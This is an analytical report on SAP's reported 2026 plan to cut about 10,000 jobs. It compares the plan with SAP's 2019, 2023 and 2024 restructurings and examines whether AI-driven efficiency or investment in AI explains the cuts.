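# SAP's reported 2026 plan to cut 10,000 jobs, compared with its earlier AI-linked restructuring programs

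## SAP and how its job-cutting programs work

SAP is a German software company based in Walldorf. Other organisations use its enterprise resource planning (ERP) software to keep their accounts, buy supplies, manage stock and deliveries, pay their staff and deal with customers. SAP is Europe's largest software company, according to Eurofound's *SAP, Internal restructuring in World* (2024), an entry in an EU agency's database of large job cuts. The same database has entries for three SAP restructuring programs since 2019, which are company-wide plans to cut or move positions or retrain staff. *SAP ‘continuously reviews its organization’ as 10,000 job cuts loom* (Dina, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SAP is preparing to cut at least 10,000 jobs as it reshapes its business around AI. SAP has not confirmed a plan.

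### What SAP sells and who works there

SAP used to rely on licences for its income. A customer bought the right to install the software on its own computers, then paid a yearly fee for support. Under a cloud subscription, the customer pays for access for a set term and SAP runs the software.

SAP's shift from software licences to cloud subscriptions is far along. In its half-year report, SAP (2026) reported revenue of €19.4 billion for January to June 2026, including €12.2 billion, or 63%, from cloud subscriptions. Support for licensed software still brought in €4.9 billion, and consulting and other services €2.0 billion. New licences brought in only €247 million, about a third less than a year earlier. Quarterly revenue passed €10 billion for the first time in the next quarter, reaching €10.27 billion, with €6.67 billion from the cloud, according to EconoTimes' *SAP Crosses €10 Billion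 in Quarterly Revenue* (2026).

The move to the cloud changes what SAP needs people for. Customers' cloud systems need people to run them, and SAP's cost of providing cloud services rose 22% in the first half of 2026, about as fast as cloud revenue. Support revenue fell 9% over the same months, and SAP expects that decline to speed up. These changes would give SAP reason to move staff around even without AI, so the cloud is a possible alternative explanation whenever SAP gives AI as the reason for a restructuring.

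SAP now sells AI features on top of its older products under the name Business AI. They include an assistant called Joule and a growing set of agents. The agents are programs that carry out a business process from start to finish, with a human overseeing them and making important decisions. SAP expects to have deployed more than 400 agents by the end of 2026.

On 30 June 2026 SAP had 112,019 full-time equivalents (FTE), a measure that counts part-time jobs as fractions of full-time ones. Research and development was the largest group, with 38,309. Sales and marketing had 27,382, services had 18,741, and what SAP calls "cloud and software" had 14,752. The rest were in administration and infrastructure. About 46% of the total were in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, 29% in Asia and the Pacific, and 25% in the Americas.

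Headcount normally means the number of people employed, but SAP also uses the word as a heading for tables of full-time equivalents (FTE), which makes the two measures easy to confuse. SAP's *Social Performance* data list 111,397 people and 110,650 FTE at the end of 2025. The difference of 747 is under 1% of the workforce and small beside a program of 10,000 positions, but it can distort year-on-year comparisons. SAP grew by about 1,500 FTE during 2025, so comparing people in one year with FTE in the other would misstate that growth by about half.

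### From announcement to last departure

SAP usually announces restructurings with its full-year results in late January, as Dina notes, and it followed this pattern in 2024. Late in the evening of 23 January, shortly before releasing its annual results, SAP (2024) published a notice under the EU's market-abuse rules, which require listed companies to release price-sensitive news to all investors at once. The notice gave the number of affected positions (about 8,000), a provisional budget and a forecast of year-end headcount. It did not name any departments or countries, so nobody outside management could tell whose jobs were affected.

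The budget covers severance pay, early retirement and the program's other costs. SAP reports these as restructuring expenses on a separate line of its income statement, so a large program is easy to spot. It excludes them from non-IFRS operating profit, the profit measure it uses for its targets. In the first half of 2026, restructuring expenses were €19 million, far too little for a company-wide program.

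Talks with employee representatives follow. In Germany, management negotiates the terms of job cuts with the works council, which employees elect. SAP's *Social Data* reported that about half of employees had a union, a works council or a collective agreement, so the German procedure does not describe the whole company. Fewer than half of SAP's employees work in Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined, according to the company's figures, so Dina's claim that most work in Germany cannot be right. The 2024 talks in Germany ended in an agreement that aimed the leave offer at employees over 55, according to Eurofound.

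A voluntary leave program offers employees severance pay or early retirement, which they may accept or refuse. How many accept depends on the terms. In Börsen-Zeitung's *A conversation with SAP-CFO Dominik Asam*, SAP's chief financial officer said the company had "deliberately designed the programmes to ensure a high level of acceptance". Acceptance was high, and by July 2024 SAP had raised its count of affected positions from 8,000 to between 9,000 and 10,000, an increase Eurofound attributes to the number of employees willing to leave.

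SAP can also turn down employees who want to take part. Eurofound's *SAP, Internal restructuring in Germany* (2024) records that more than 5,000 German employees showed interest in the scheme, but that SAP limited it to nearly 3,500 to keep skills it needed. Nearly 2,800 of those accepted took early retirement and more than 600 took severance pay.

The size of a program depends partly on how good the exit offer was. When eligibility depends on age, the people who leave are mostly selected by age, and a 58-year-old engineer who retires early may not have held a job that AI can do. SAP can reject applicants, which gives it some control over which jobs are cut, but the number of volunteers is still weak evidence about automation.

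Employees in affected positions who stay at SAP retrain for other work there, which the company calls re-skilling. SAP also keeps hiring while a program runs. In the January 2024 notice, it expected to end the year with a headcount "similar to current levels" despite the 8,000 affected positions, which implies that it planned to hire about as many people as it lost. A program takes a year or more to complete. SAP's *Financial Performance* review for 2024 gave early 2025 as the expected end of the program announced that January.

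### Positions, departures, dismissals and headcount

A hypothetical company announces 100 affected positions. Sixty of the people in those positions accept an offer and leave, and the other 40 retrain and stay. The company hires 65 new people over the same months, so it ends up with five more employees than it had at the start.

The number of affected positions alone doesn't show whether a company will be larger or smaller after a program. In this program, 100 positions are affected and 60 people leave, none of them dismissed, but the company hires 65 people, so its headcount rises by five. A newspaper could justifiably report that the company is cutting 100 jobs or that it is growing, but not that it fired 100 people. If the company hired 20 people instead of 65, it would shrink by 40, and the number of affected positions would still be 100.

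Dismissal here means compulsory redundancy, in which the employer ends the contract for business reasons whether or not the employee agrees. Someone who signs a severance agreement has not been dismissed in this sense, although "voluntary" can overstate how free the choice was if the employee expected a worse offer later.

Press coverage of the 2024 program confused these counts in opposite ways. The Stack's *Firing 10,000 staff cost SAP €2.5 billion* treated affected positions as dismissals. TechRadar's *Thousands of SAP employees are getting new jobs* treated them as transfers, with nobody fired. Eurofound's database lists the program as 9,000 to 10,000 "planned job losses", which doesn't account for retraining. Neither headline fits the German part of the program, where almost everyone left SAP by agreement.

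SAP's notice does not show how many people were dismissed elsewhere. The company expected voluntary leave and retraining together to cover "the majority" of the 8,000 positions, which could mean anywhere from 4,001 to 7,999. It did not say how many positions each would cover.

Ordinary turnover and acquisitions also change SAP's headcount, independently of any program. SAP's published turnover rate counts everyone who leaves the company and excludes internal transfers. It fell from 8.2% at the end of 2025 to 5.6% by the middle of 2026, as the effect of the restructuring wore off. In a workforce of about 110,000, 5.6% is some 6,000 people, so SAP could shrink by thousands without an announcement if it left vacancies open. Acquisitions add staff. SAP's workforce grew by 1,369 FTE in the first half of 2026, including 503 from a company it had bought.

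SAP's workforce grew during 2024 while its restructuring program was well under way. Its *Social Performance* data show an increase from 107,602 full-time equivalents at the start of the year to 109,121 at the end.

### Two meanings of an AI-linked cut

SAP gave two AI-related reasons for the 2024 program in a single notice. It would increase its focus on growth areas, "in particular Business AI", and it would reorganise its operations to gain "AI-driven efficiencies". Either claim could be true even if the other is false.

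The first is the investment claim, that SAP is moving money and people towards building and selling AI products. In a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, chief executive Christian Klein described a shift of investment to "strategic growth areas, above all Business AI". On this account, SAP cuts a position to spend the salary on something else, whether or not AI can do any of the departing employee's work. The mix of jobs should then change while the total stays level or even rises. The investment pays off if customers buy and use the products.

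The efficiency claim is that AI already does some of the work of SAP's staff, or soon will, so SAP needs fewer people for the same output. Breakingviews' *Capital Calls* (2024), a Reuters commentary column, took this view the day after the announcement, arguing that SAP could cut 8,000 jobs because AI was letting its staff do more tasks, and faster. That goes well beyond the notice, in which SAP presented the efficiencies as an aim and did not tie any number of positions to them. SAP also listed "organizational synergies", roughly the savings from merging overlapping teams, which don't require AI.

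SAP still claims, cautiously, that AI makes it more efficient. In its 2026 half-year report, it forecast that operating expenses in 2027 would grow at 80% to 90% of the rate of revenue growth, and attributed this partly to its internal use of its own AI tools. Costs would still rise under that forecast, so it does not by itself imply a smaller workforce.

The invented company shows why the investment claim and the efficiency claim need different evidence. Suppose its 100 affected positions were all in customer support and its 65 new hires were all AI engineers. The hiring fits the investment claim, though one would still need to find out whether the engineers built anything customers wanted. Headcount can't settle whether AI has made the support department more efficient. That claim could be true even though the company grew by five people, and it could be false even if the company had shrunk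 by 40. Testing it would require knowing how many customer requests the smaller department now handles and whether AI tools account for the difference. Customers may be sending fewer requests since they moved to the cloud, or an outside contractor may have taken over part of the work.

### The programs by date

- 2019: SAP runs a company-wide restructuring program, the earliest in this comparison.
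- 2023: SAP announces a program to cut about 3,000 jobs.
- 23 January 2024: SAP announces a program for about 8,000 affected positions, which it later raises to between 9,000 and 10,000.
- 26 November 2026: Bloomberg reports that SAP is preparing to cut at least 10,000 jobs; SAP has confirmed nothing.

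## Insider reports of the November 2026 plan

Nearly all the public detail about SAP's 2026 plan comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Bloomberg published the first report, by Christina Kyriasoglou, on 26 November 2026. The German business magazine WirtschaftsWoche followed a day later, citing its own insiders. Most other coverage retold Bloomberg's article, sometimes with significant changes.

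### Bloomberg's account

Kyriasoglou attributed her report to people familiar with the matter, a description that doesn't show how many people she spoke to or whether they were in management, on the works council or at an outside adviser. According to Dina, they told her that SAP was preparing to cut at least 10,000 jobs, or at least 9% of its workforce. SAP had asked every department to find areas to cut, with the main focus on sales and on product and engineering. The total could still change in talks with labour representatives.

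Bloomberg wrote in its headline that SAP was "weighing" the cuts, which is weaker than "planning" them. In *SAP erwägt Abbau von mindestens 10.000 Stellen*, a German summary of the first two days of coverage, Cornelißen (2026) also stresses that SAP has not yet decided anything. He repeats Bloomberg's explanation for the possible cuts, that Klein wants to fundamentally change how SAP develops and sells software and to build AI tools deeper into its applications.

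The functions named in Bloomberg's report appear to be SAP's two largest groups, so even a cut spread evenly across the company would fall mostly on them. Research and development and sales and marketing had 65,691 full-time equivalents between them in June 2026, or 59% of the total. The cut would be focused on these groups only if they bore more than that share of it. If they bore all 10,000 job losses, they would lose about 15% of their staff. These figures are rough because SAP's reporting categories may not match what Bloomberg's sources meant by "product and engineering". Bloomberg's report is still more specific than SAP's January 2024 notice, which named no departments.

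Bloomberg's account of the motive includes both of the AI claims that SAP made in 2024. Building AI tools into the applications is the investment claim. Changing how SAP writes and sells software is closer to the efficiency claim, since a company that develops software differently may need fewer developers, although it may only need different ones. Other outlets reported only one of the claims. Deutscher (2026), in *SAP reportedly plans to lay off 10,000+ employees amid AI push*, tied the cuts to SAP's efforts to put more AI features into its products. *KI kostet 10.000 SAP-Mitarbeiter den Job* ("AI costs 10,000 SAP employees their jobs"), published by the Austrian tabloid Heute (2026), presents the efficiency claim in its headline as an accomplished fact. Nothing in the summaries of Bloomberg's report supports that, because the sources described where SAP was looking for cuts and did not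 claim that AI was already doing the work there.

SAP's revenue and adjusted profit both beat analysts' expectations in the latest quarter, according to Deutscher, so falling sales are not an obvious alternative explanation. Pressure from shareholders is more plausible. *$250 billion SAP surveyed over 4,000 workers and managers* (Fore, 2026) reports that SAP's share price was down about 15% for the year at the start of December. A lower share price gives the company a reason to promise lower costs whether or not AI can replace anyone. This motive is inferred from the share price, and none of the reported insiders mentioned it.

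### WirtschaftsWoche's insiders

WirtschaftsWoche's headline, "Es kursieren bereits Listen" ("Lists are already circulating"), quotes one of its sources. Cornelißen summarises the article in a text labelled as AI-assisted and checked by an editor. The insider said that SAP had firmed up the plans some weeks earlier, that quotas varied by area, and that some departments were to cut as much as 20%. SAP would announce the program around the time of its annual results in late January 2027.

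By "lists," the insider could mean savings targets for each team, which are set early in planning, or the names of people managers had already chosen. The insider's other remarks, about quotas, fit the first meaning better.

The 20% figure is compatible with Bloomberg's 9% only if it applies to a fairly small part of the company. If SAP cut a fifth of research and development and a fifth of sales and marketing, about 13,100 positions would go, even without cuts in other departments. That isn't impossible, because Bloomberg's 10,000 is a minimum. More modestly, 20% could be the upper end for particular units. If units with a fifth of SAP's staff had a quota of 20%, they would account for about 4,500 of the 10,000 positions, and the rest of the company would need to cut only about 6%.

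If SAP were cutting jobs because AI had taken over their tasks, managers would probably identify those tasks first and then work out how many jobs to cut. Under a quota, a department gets the number first and then looks for positions to cut. Management may have set higher quotas where it expects AI to save the most labour, but the quotas could also differ because some products are losing customers or some teams overlap. The quotas alone don't show which of these explanations is correct.

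The insider also said that the more people volunteered to leave in Germany, the fewer would have to go in the United States. If that is right, SAP is working towards a worldwide total and will let departures in one country reduce the cuts needed in another. An American engineer's chance of losing a job would then depend partly on how many German colleagues took early retirement, which has nothing to do with whether AI can do the engineer's work. This account comes secondhand from one person, but it is consistent with the German part of the 2024 program, in which SAP aimed its offer at employees over 55.

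An employee representative confirmed the January timetable to WirtschaftsWoche, the only detail for which the magazine had a second source. It is also the easiest detail to guess, since SAP usually announces restructurings in January. The representative may have known the timetable directly, because management has to negotiate with the works council, or may have inferred it from past announcements.

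### What SAP and Klein said

In its first reply, SAP told Bloomberg on Thursday that it "continuously reviews its organization" to keep it in line with its strategy and its customers' needs. The company would not say whether it planned any cuts and did not mention AI.

By Friday SAP had given WirtschaftsWoche a longer answer, saying that AI was rapidly changing its business environment and that roles and functions would continue to evolve. It said it had made no decisions on further measures and did not comment on speculation. *SAP erwägt neuen massiven Stellenabbau* (2026), from the Swiss trade publication Inside IT, reports a similar reply. A week later, on 3 December, Fore quoted SAP in English as saying that "no decisions have been made regarding any further measures".

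That sentence is consistent with Bloomberg's report. A company can ask every department for savings and circulate targets before its board has decided anything, and Bloomberg's own sources described the plan as unfinished. SAP also has reasons not to say "decided" until it is ready to announce a program, because the news can move its share price and the German terms are still negotiable.

Inside IT took SAP's stock phrases as a sign that something was being planned, since companies tend to use them when job cuts are coming. SAP could have calmed its staff by denying that it was preparing cuts, so the missing denial is some evidence of a plan. It is weak evidence, though, because a company that never comments on speculation would give the same answer with or without a plan. SAP's longer statement is more useful for its stated reasons than as evidence of the plan itself. In it, SAP said on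 the record that AI is changing its business and that jobs will change as a result, but it gave no number.

According to *SAP gibt keine Jobgarantie bei KI-Transformation* (2026), Klein said in early December that he would not guarantee employees that their present tasks would survive, given how fast AI is advancing. The headline translates as "SAP gives no job guarantee", which goes further than the sentence below it, where the German word is *Tätigkeiten*, meaning tasks or activities. An employee could lose all of today's tasks and still work for SAP after retraining, so Klein's remark is as consistent with a retraining program as with departures.

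The remark also fits a commentary Klein wrote for Fortune in May, which Fore quotes. Klein argued that AI models alone would not improve a company's results, and that people should define priorities and answer for the outcome while intelligent systems "coordinate and execute". He was writing about SAP's customers, but if SAP divided its own work this way, the tasks most at risk would be those that consist mainly of execution. Klein did not draw that conclusion in the passages Fore quotes.

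### Nine percent, every ninth job and 15,000

Bloomberg's figure of "at least 9%" depends on which count of SAP's workforce is used. Ten thousand jobs are 9.1% of 110,000, the round figure in most of the coverage, but 8.9% of the 112,019 full-time equivalents SAP had in June 2026 and 8.8% of the roughly 113,000 employees Inside IT gives as the current total. Bloomberg's figure is therefore slightly high on the two newer counts, and Deutscher's "more than 9%" is correct only for the older count of 110,000. These differences are too small to matter by themselves.

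Some retellings added much larger errors. trend.at's *SAP plant Jobabbau von 10 Prozent weltweit* (2026), an agency text on the website of an Austrian business magazine, gives at least 9% in its first paragraph but rounds this up to 10% in the headline. MOZ's *IT-Konzern aus Baden-Württemberg*, from a regional German newspaper, turned the figure into "jede neunte Stelle" (every ninth job), which is 11.1% of jobs rather than 9%, or about one in eleven. The writer seems to have mistaken 9% for one in nine, which adds about 2,400 jobs to Bloomberg's minimum.

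A higher figure appeared on 3 December, when the Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin published *SAP im Umbruch*. The article's introduction states that up to 15,000 jobs could go but gives no source. That total is consistent with Bloomberg's "at least 10,000", and with WirtschaftsWoche's quotas if many departments were near the 20% end. But neither outlet's insiders gave that figure in the accounts that Dina and Cornelißen relay.

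Cornelißen, citing the German technology news site heise, also gives a figure of around 15,000, but for jobs SAP has added since the 2024 program. Someone may have mistaken jobs added for jobs at risk, or Industriemagazin may have had its own source. Without such a source, Industriemagazin's figure deserves much less weight than Bloomberg's.

The table below converts each wording into jobs, using SAP's June 2026 workforce of 112,019 full-time equivalents.

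| Wording | Where it appears | Share of workforce | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10,000 jobs | Bloomberg | 8.9% | 10,000 |
| At least 9% | Bloomberg | 9.0% | 10,082 |
| Around 10% | trend.at, headline | 10.0% | 11,202 |
| Every ninth job | MOZ | 11.1% | 12,447 |
| Up to 15,000 jobs | Industriemagazin | 13.4% | 15,000 |

Bloomberg's minimum did not change. The other totals came from rounding, a mistake with fractions and a number with no stated source, but a reader who saw all these figures in order might think the plan had grown by half within a week.

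### How much independent support there is

trend.at, Inside IT and Deutscher all credit Bloomberg for the figures, and Euronews' *SAP prüft laut Medien KI-Umbau mit mindestens 10.000 Stellen* (2026) credits "media" in its headline. Because these outlets add no new sources, the number of articles about the plan is little evidence that the report is well founded.

*SAP eyes 10,000 job cuts in AI-driven restructuring* (2026), in the Pakistani newspaper The News International, made a stronger claim: that Reuters had "confirmed" the news on Friday, citing people familiar with the matter. This wording does not show whether Reuters had its own sources or was only repeating Bloomberg, because news agencies often run short items on another outlet's scoop and carry over its description of the sources. It is therefore safer not to count this as a second confirmation.

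SAP is probably preparing a job-cutting program. Bloomberg's sources and WirtschaftsWoche's insider both describe one that reaches across the company. Bloomberg's sources described a request to every department, and WirtschaftsWoche's insider described quotas that vary by area. A week before Bloomberg's article, SAP's finance chief said publicly that he expected headcount to stop rising, which supports the reported direction but not the reported size of the cuts.

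The details are less well supported, because most of them come from only one outlet. Only Bloomberg's sources gave the figure of 10,000 and named the main functions, and only WirtschaftsWoche reported the lists and the 20% quotas. Even where the two outlets agree, their sources may overlap. WirtschaftsWoche also published after Bloomberg, so its insider could have known what Bloomberg had reported.

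People who leak an unfinished plan may have motives that favour a large, round figure. Someone on the employees' side might want to alert colleagues before the talks begin. Someone in management might want investors to hear about savings early, or might start with a high number to make the final one look like a concession. There is no evidence that any of this happened here, but the sources are anonymous, so it can't be ruled out.

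Even honest, well-informed sources could not yet know the final number, because it depends on unfinished negotiations and on how many employees accept the resulting offer. News outlets can also repeat an early figure years after it has been corrected. High acceptance pushed up SAP's 2024 figure within six months, but Inside IT was still giving the original 8,000 in November 2026.

The split between countries is just as uncertain. Cornelißen notes that none of the reports he summarises gives a figure for Germany. Deutscher suggests that the cuts may fall mainly elsewhere, because Bloomberg reported a German job guarantee through 2028, though others dispute that it exists. Even if it does, her inference would be weak, because a guarantee against dismissal doesn't stop people from leaving by agreement. Such departures in Germany made up more than a third of the 2024 program's worldwide total.

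The coverage gives no insider estimate of the new plan's cost; the €3 billion it mentions is the cost of the 2024 program. No one specified how many of the 10,000 positions would be cut through compulsory redundancy, how many employees would retrain, or how many people SAP would hire in the meantime. Deutscher's headline refers to layoffs of more than 10,000 employees, but Bloomberg's figure refers to positions.

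If SAP announces the plan in January 2027, it would confirm only some of the reported details. If the notice is as sparse as the one from 2024, Bloomberg's report that the cuts focus on developers and sales staff could remain unconfirmed for months after the program begins.

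## What SAP announced in 2019, 2023 and 2024

SAP published less about its three earlier programs than insiders have already disclosed about the 2026 plan. It announced each program in a paragraph or two of a results statement or stock-market notice, and executives added details in interviews and on calls with investors. In 2019, for instance, people speaking for SAP gave the number of jobs and the link to AI, neither of which was in the written announcement.

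### 2019: AI as one of four growth areas

SAP announced its first company-wide restructuring since 2015 on 29 January 2019, in its results statement for 2018 (SAP, 2019). Management wanted to "further simplify company structures and processes" and keep staff skills in line with customer demand. It planned to put the savings into unnamed "strategic growth areas". SAP gave no number of positions in the paragraph announcing the program and did not mention AI there. Elsewhere in the statement, it mentioned AI only as one of several technologies in its SAP Leonardo product family.

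In 2019, an SAP spokesperson said that about 4,400 employees would leave "across all board areas", meaning every division that reports to a member of the executive board (Busvine and Jenkin, 2019, *SAP to slash 4400 staff in company-wide restructure*). SAP planned to offer early retirement in four countries and voluntary redundancy in Germany and several others. Luka Mucic, then its finance chief, called the plan "a completely voluntary programme" (AFP, 2019, *Billion-euro SAP restructuring to cost 4,400 jobs*). Management gave analysts no details of changes to the organisational chart (The Register, 2019).

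In 2019, Bill McDermott, then SAP's chief executive, told reporters that the company would move people to the areas it needed most, and listed AI, blockchain, the internet of things (machines and other objects that send data over the internet) and quantum computing. He was linking the restructuring to investment in AI five years before the 2024 notice. He did not suggest that AI was doing anyone's work.

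SAP's hiring plans fit his account. According to Eurofound's entry for the 2019 program, SAP planned to recruit about 8,000 people, with new staff joining its AI, internet of things and quantum computing teams. SAP had 96,498 full-time equivalents at the start of the year. Subtracting 4,400 and adding 8,000 gives 100,098, just over the 100,000 that SAP forecast for December. The spokesperson said the program was "not about shrinking the company".

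McDermott's list is also a reason to be cautious about explaining job cuts by growth areas. Blockchain was fashionable in early 2019, and of the four areas he named, only AI appears in SAP's notice five years later. Executives choose such examples partly with investors in mind. The written reason for the cuts, simpler structures and better-matched skills, did not depend on the technologies he named.

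### 2023: a program justified without AI

SAP (2023) announced a much smaller program on 26 January, again with its annual results. The company called it a "targeted restructuring program in selected areas" and expected it to affect about 2.5% of employees. It said it wanted to adapt its operations and software sales to the cloud, strengthen its core business and make its processes more efficient. The statement did not give AI as a reason, and its closest reference to AI was a mention of machine learning in the standard company description at the end.

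Klein gave investors a slightly different figure that day. AllMind's transcript, *SAP Q4 2022 Earnings Call* (2023), has him citing "up to 3,000 positions" and a headcount reduction of about 2.5%. SAP had 111,961 full-time equivalents at the time, so 2.5% was about 2,800. The gap of 200 could be rounding, or people who would lose their positions but find other work at SAP. Neither Klein nor Mucic gave AI as a reason in their prepared remarks, and neither said whether SAP would rely on voluntary offers.

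Klein connected the program to particular products, saying SAP would narrow both its industry software and its customer experience software, which companies use for sales, marketing and customer service, to specific industries. He also announced that SAP might sell its stake in Qualtrics, an American maker of survey software. But CRN's *SAP To Cut Up To 3,000 Jobs* reported that the company gave few details about where the cuts would fall, and Eurofound recorded the departments as unconfirmed.

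The product decision is still an ordinary and plausible reason for job cuts, because a company that offers fewer kinds of software needs fewer people to develop and sell it, regardless of what AI can do.

Klein did not cite AI as a reason for cutting 3,000 positions, although he evidently expected it to save labour at SAP. ChatGPT had come out two months earlier, and he was already telling reporters that AI would automate many of the answers to the millions of how-to questions SAP receives. He was more doubtful about programming, and did not believe that such technology could write a new logistics application by itself.

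### January 2024: the two AI claims

SAP's January 2024 announcement mentioned AI twice, but much of the surrounding text came from 2019. SAP had promised then to "further increase focus on its key strategic growth areas", and in 2024 it repeated the promise and added "in particular Business AI". In both years SAP said the program would keep its skills and resources in line with future needs, and forecast a "minor cost benefit" for the first year.

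Most of SAP's rationale for the 2024 restructuring predates the references to AI and is close to the reason the company gave in 2019. The strategy may still have been new, because companies reuse wording that their lawyers have already approved.

"In particular Business AI" refers to investment. The next morning, Klein said SAP would spend almost €1 billion over two years developing AI functions for customers, according to Insider Monkey's *SAP SE (NYSE:SAP) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2024). Dominik Asam, who had succeeded Mucic as finance chief, added that spending on Business AI would use up most of the restructuring's 2024 savings. The notice also said headcount would stay "similar to current levels" because of reinvestment.

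The phrase "AI-driven efficiencies" refers to labour. On the call, Klein spoke of "new efficiencies powered by AI across the business" but did not name any task that AI had taken over.

Asam's remarks suggest that most of these efficiencies did not exist yet when SAP announced the job cuts. He told investors that SAP was increasing its investment in Business AI "to drive automation", and that the benefits would become more apparent in later years. If so, AI could have been a reason for the cuts only because management expected to need fewer people in the future. Asam did not separate AI for customers from AI for SAP's own offices, so some of the internal tools may have been further along than he implied.

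Klein also separated AI from the job cuts when he explained how SAP would raise its profits faster. He named four sources: a sales model built around the cloud, a narrower range of products, AI "across all functions and processes", and a faster "workforce transformation". He placed the restructuring under the last of these, which he said was meant to get the best skills into the right places. The categories could overlap, since an employee whose tasks AI takes over is an obvious candidate for retraining. Still, if Klein believed that AI had made 8,000 positions unnecessary, this was a natural place to say so, and he talked about skills instead.

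### How SAP planned to cut the 8,000 positions

The notice did not say how many of the 8,000 positions voluntary leave would cover. TechTarget's *SAP restructuring focuses on AI, affects 8,000 employees* reports that Klein, at a press conference in Walldorf, said he hoped to handle two-thirds, or about 5,300, through voluntary measures such as early retirement. SAP would also spend more than €100 million on education to help employees move into growth areas. That is a substantial budget, about €37,000 per person if all of the other 2,700 retrained.

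Klein told investors that SAP would make "every possible effort" to rely on retraining and voluntary exits. This was a weaker commitment than the "completely voluntary" program Mucic had described in 2019, because it left SAP the option of compulsory redundancies.

The two-thirds figure also changes how the programs compare in size. The 4,400 employees counted in 2019 would all leave SAP, whereas some people in the 8,000 positions counted in 2024 would stay. If Klein's hope came true and the others all retrained, about 5,300 people would leave, only about a fifth more than in 2019. If nobody retrained, all 8,000 would leave, almost twice as many as in 2019.

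Klein said SAP would balance the cuts across its business units and regions. That is hard to reconcile with AI efficiency as the main cause. A year earlier, Klein had said AI was far more promising for routine support questions than for writing business applications, so cuts that followed AI's abilities should have been much larger in some departments than in others. An even spread looks more like a savings target that management divided among its units. But "balanced" is vague, and a chief executive announcing job cuts has good reason to make them sound fair.

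### July 2024: from 8,000 to as many as 10,000

On 22 July 2024, with its second-quarter results, SAP raised its estimate to between 9,000 and 10,000 positions, 12.5% to 25% more than six months earlier. The main methods were still voluntary leave and retraining, and the aims still included "AI-driven efficiencies" (Euronews, 2024). SAP still expected headcount to end the year at about its 2023 level, and now expected to complete the program in early 2025, according to Constellation Research's *SAP Q2 cloud ERP revenue up 33%*.

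Eurofound attributes the expansion to many employees being willing to leave. Fudzilla (2024), a small technology news site, gives this as the main reason for the program's higher cost. Neither mentions any advance in AI between January and July that would have let SAP manage with fewer people.

The last 1,000 to 2,000 affected positions are therefore evidence against AI efficiency as the cause. The increase is less informative about the first 8,000, because management chose that number before making any offers. SAP could turn volunteers away, so it presumably could have kept to its original total.

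Even 2,000 extra departures would be under 2% of the workforce, which is consistent with the unchanged forecast of a "similar" headcount.

Official information about the final total is limited. *SAP SE 2024 Annual Report on Form 20-F*, an unsigned online summary of SAP's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, puts it at about 10,000 positions. That figure is plausible and is at the top of the July range, but the summary is weaker evidence than the filing itself. Eurofound lists 31 March 2025 as the program's expected end date.

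By then SAP was describing the program differently. In *Letter from the CEO*, his message to shareholders about 2024, Klein wrote that the company had moved resources to growth areas such as Business AI "while also achieving efficiencies", which SAP no longer called "AI-driven". SAP's performance review for the same year described the restructuring as a way to increase the company's focus on Business AI and did not mention efficiency from AI.

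One missing adjective is weak evidence, especially in a letter full of praise for AI. The omission is still surprising, because SAP sells AI by promising to make customers more efficient. If AI had replaced the work of thousands of SAP's own employees, that would have been excellent advertising. SAP might have kept quiet to avoid upsetting the remaining staff, but the simpler explanation is that it had no such result to report in early 2025.

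### What the AI label added

The table sets out the three programs as SAP and its executives described them. The percentages are based on full-time equivalents at the start of each year.

| | 2019 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced size | About 4,400 departures | Up to 3,000 positions | About 8,000 positions; 9,000 to 10,000 from July |
| Share of workforce | 4.6% | 2.7% | 7.4%; 8.4% to 9.3% from July |
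| Areas | All divisions | Selected areas, including customer experience and industry software | Whole company, balanced across units |
| Written reasons | Simpler structures, skills that match demand | Cloud, core business, process efficiency | Business AI, synergies, AI-driven efficiencies |
| Methods | Early retirement, voluntary redundancy, reassignment | None given | Mostly voluntary leave and retraining |
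| AI in the written reasons | No | No | Yes |
| Effect on headcount | Growth to over 100,000 | Reduction of about 2.5% | Little change by year-end |

Klein was chief executive during both the 2023 and 2024 programs, and in both years SAP was already moving to the cloud and wanted greater efficiency. In 2023 SAP said it wanted to improve its processes and use the savings to strengthen its core business, while in 2024 it said it wanted to improve its processes with AI and put much of the savings into Business AI.

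SAP expected its workforce to stay the same size after the program that cited AI, but it had described the 2023 program, which had nothing to do with AI, as a headcount reduction. If AI were replacing labour, one would expect the opposite. The contrast may partly reflect how the cuts were counted, because the 2.5% figure for 2023 probably referred to departures under the program before any new hiring. Even so, the contrast fits the investment claim better than the efficiency claim.

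AI might help explain why the 2024 program was so much larger than the 2023 one, since cutting jobs elsewhere was one way to fund an AI budget of almost €1 billion. But the 2023 program covered only selected areas and the 2024 program covered the whole company, so they would have differed in size anyway. The 2019 program is closer in scope because it was also company-wide. It reached 4.6% of the workforce, and the written reasons for it did not mention AI.

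Joshua Greenbaum, an independent software consultant interviewed by TechTarget, thought the label was mostly for investors. He said SAP was refocusing on AI "at least in a pro-forma way" because Wall Street liked it, and pointed out that the shares had reached a record in after-hours trading. The share price is poor evidence for this, since SAP had published strong cloud results and a higher profit target the same evening. Greenbaum also had no inside knowledge of the decision. The planned €1 billion is some evidence against his explanation, because it is a specific amount that investors could later ask about. His explanation is more plausible for "AI-driven efficiencies", for which SAP gave no amount, date or department.

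SAP issued the January 2024 notice under market-abuse rules, and a listed company that misleads investors risks fines and lawsuits. The figure of 8,000 and the forecast of a stable headcount are therefore good evidence of what management intended that day, although employees' choices had made the 8,000 figure out of date by July. The legal risk gives little reason to trust a phrase like "AI-driven efficiencies", because nobody could show that it was false.

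Even if SAP was sincere in citing AI, it might well have restructured in 2024 without generative AI. It had already cut about 3,000 positions in 2015, according to AFP, when it was shifting its focus to the cloud, and it announced further cuts in 2019 and 2023 without mentioning AI in its written reasons. Without generative AI, SAP would have had less reason to move so much money at once, so AI is a more convincing explanation for the program's size and where the savings went than for the choice of which jobs to cut.

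## Labour-side documents on who is affected and who is protected

Employee representatives provided some details that SAP left out of its 2024 announcements, mostly numbers by country. Neither they nor Eurofound broke the cuts down by function, such as support, sales or programming.

### Where the 2024 cuts fell

About 4,100 of the 8,000 positions in SAP's original plan were in Europe, including 2,600 in Germany. These numbers come from an internal email by SAP's European Works Council, leaked to the German business newspaper Handelsblatt in April 2024. *Staff Reps Slam SAP's Restructure as 4,100 European Jobs Hang In the Balance* (Mitchell, 2024) summarised the email in English. A European Works Council represents a company's staff in several European countries. Management must inform and consult it about cross-border decisions, but it can't veto them, and it is separate from the German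 works council.

That left 3,900 positions outside Europe, and Eurofound noted that it had no information on where they were.

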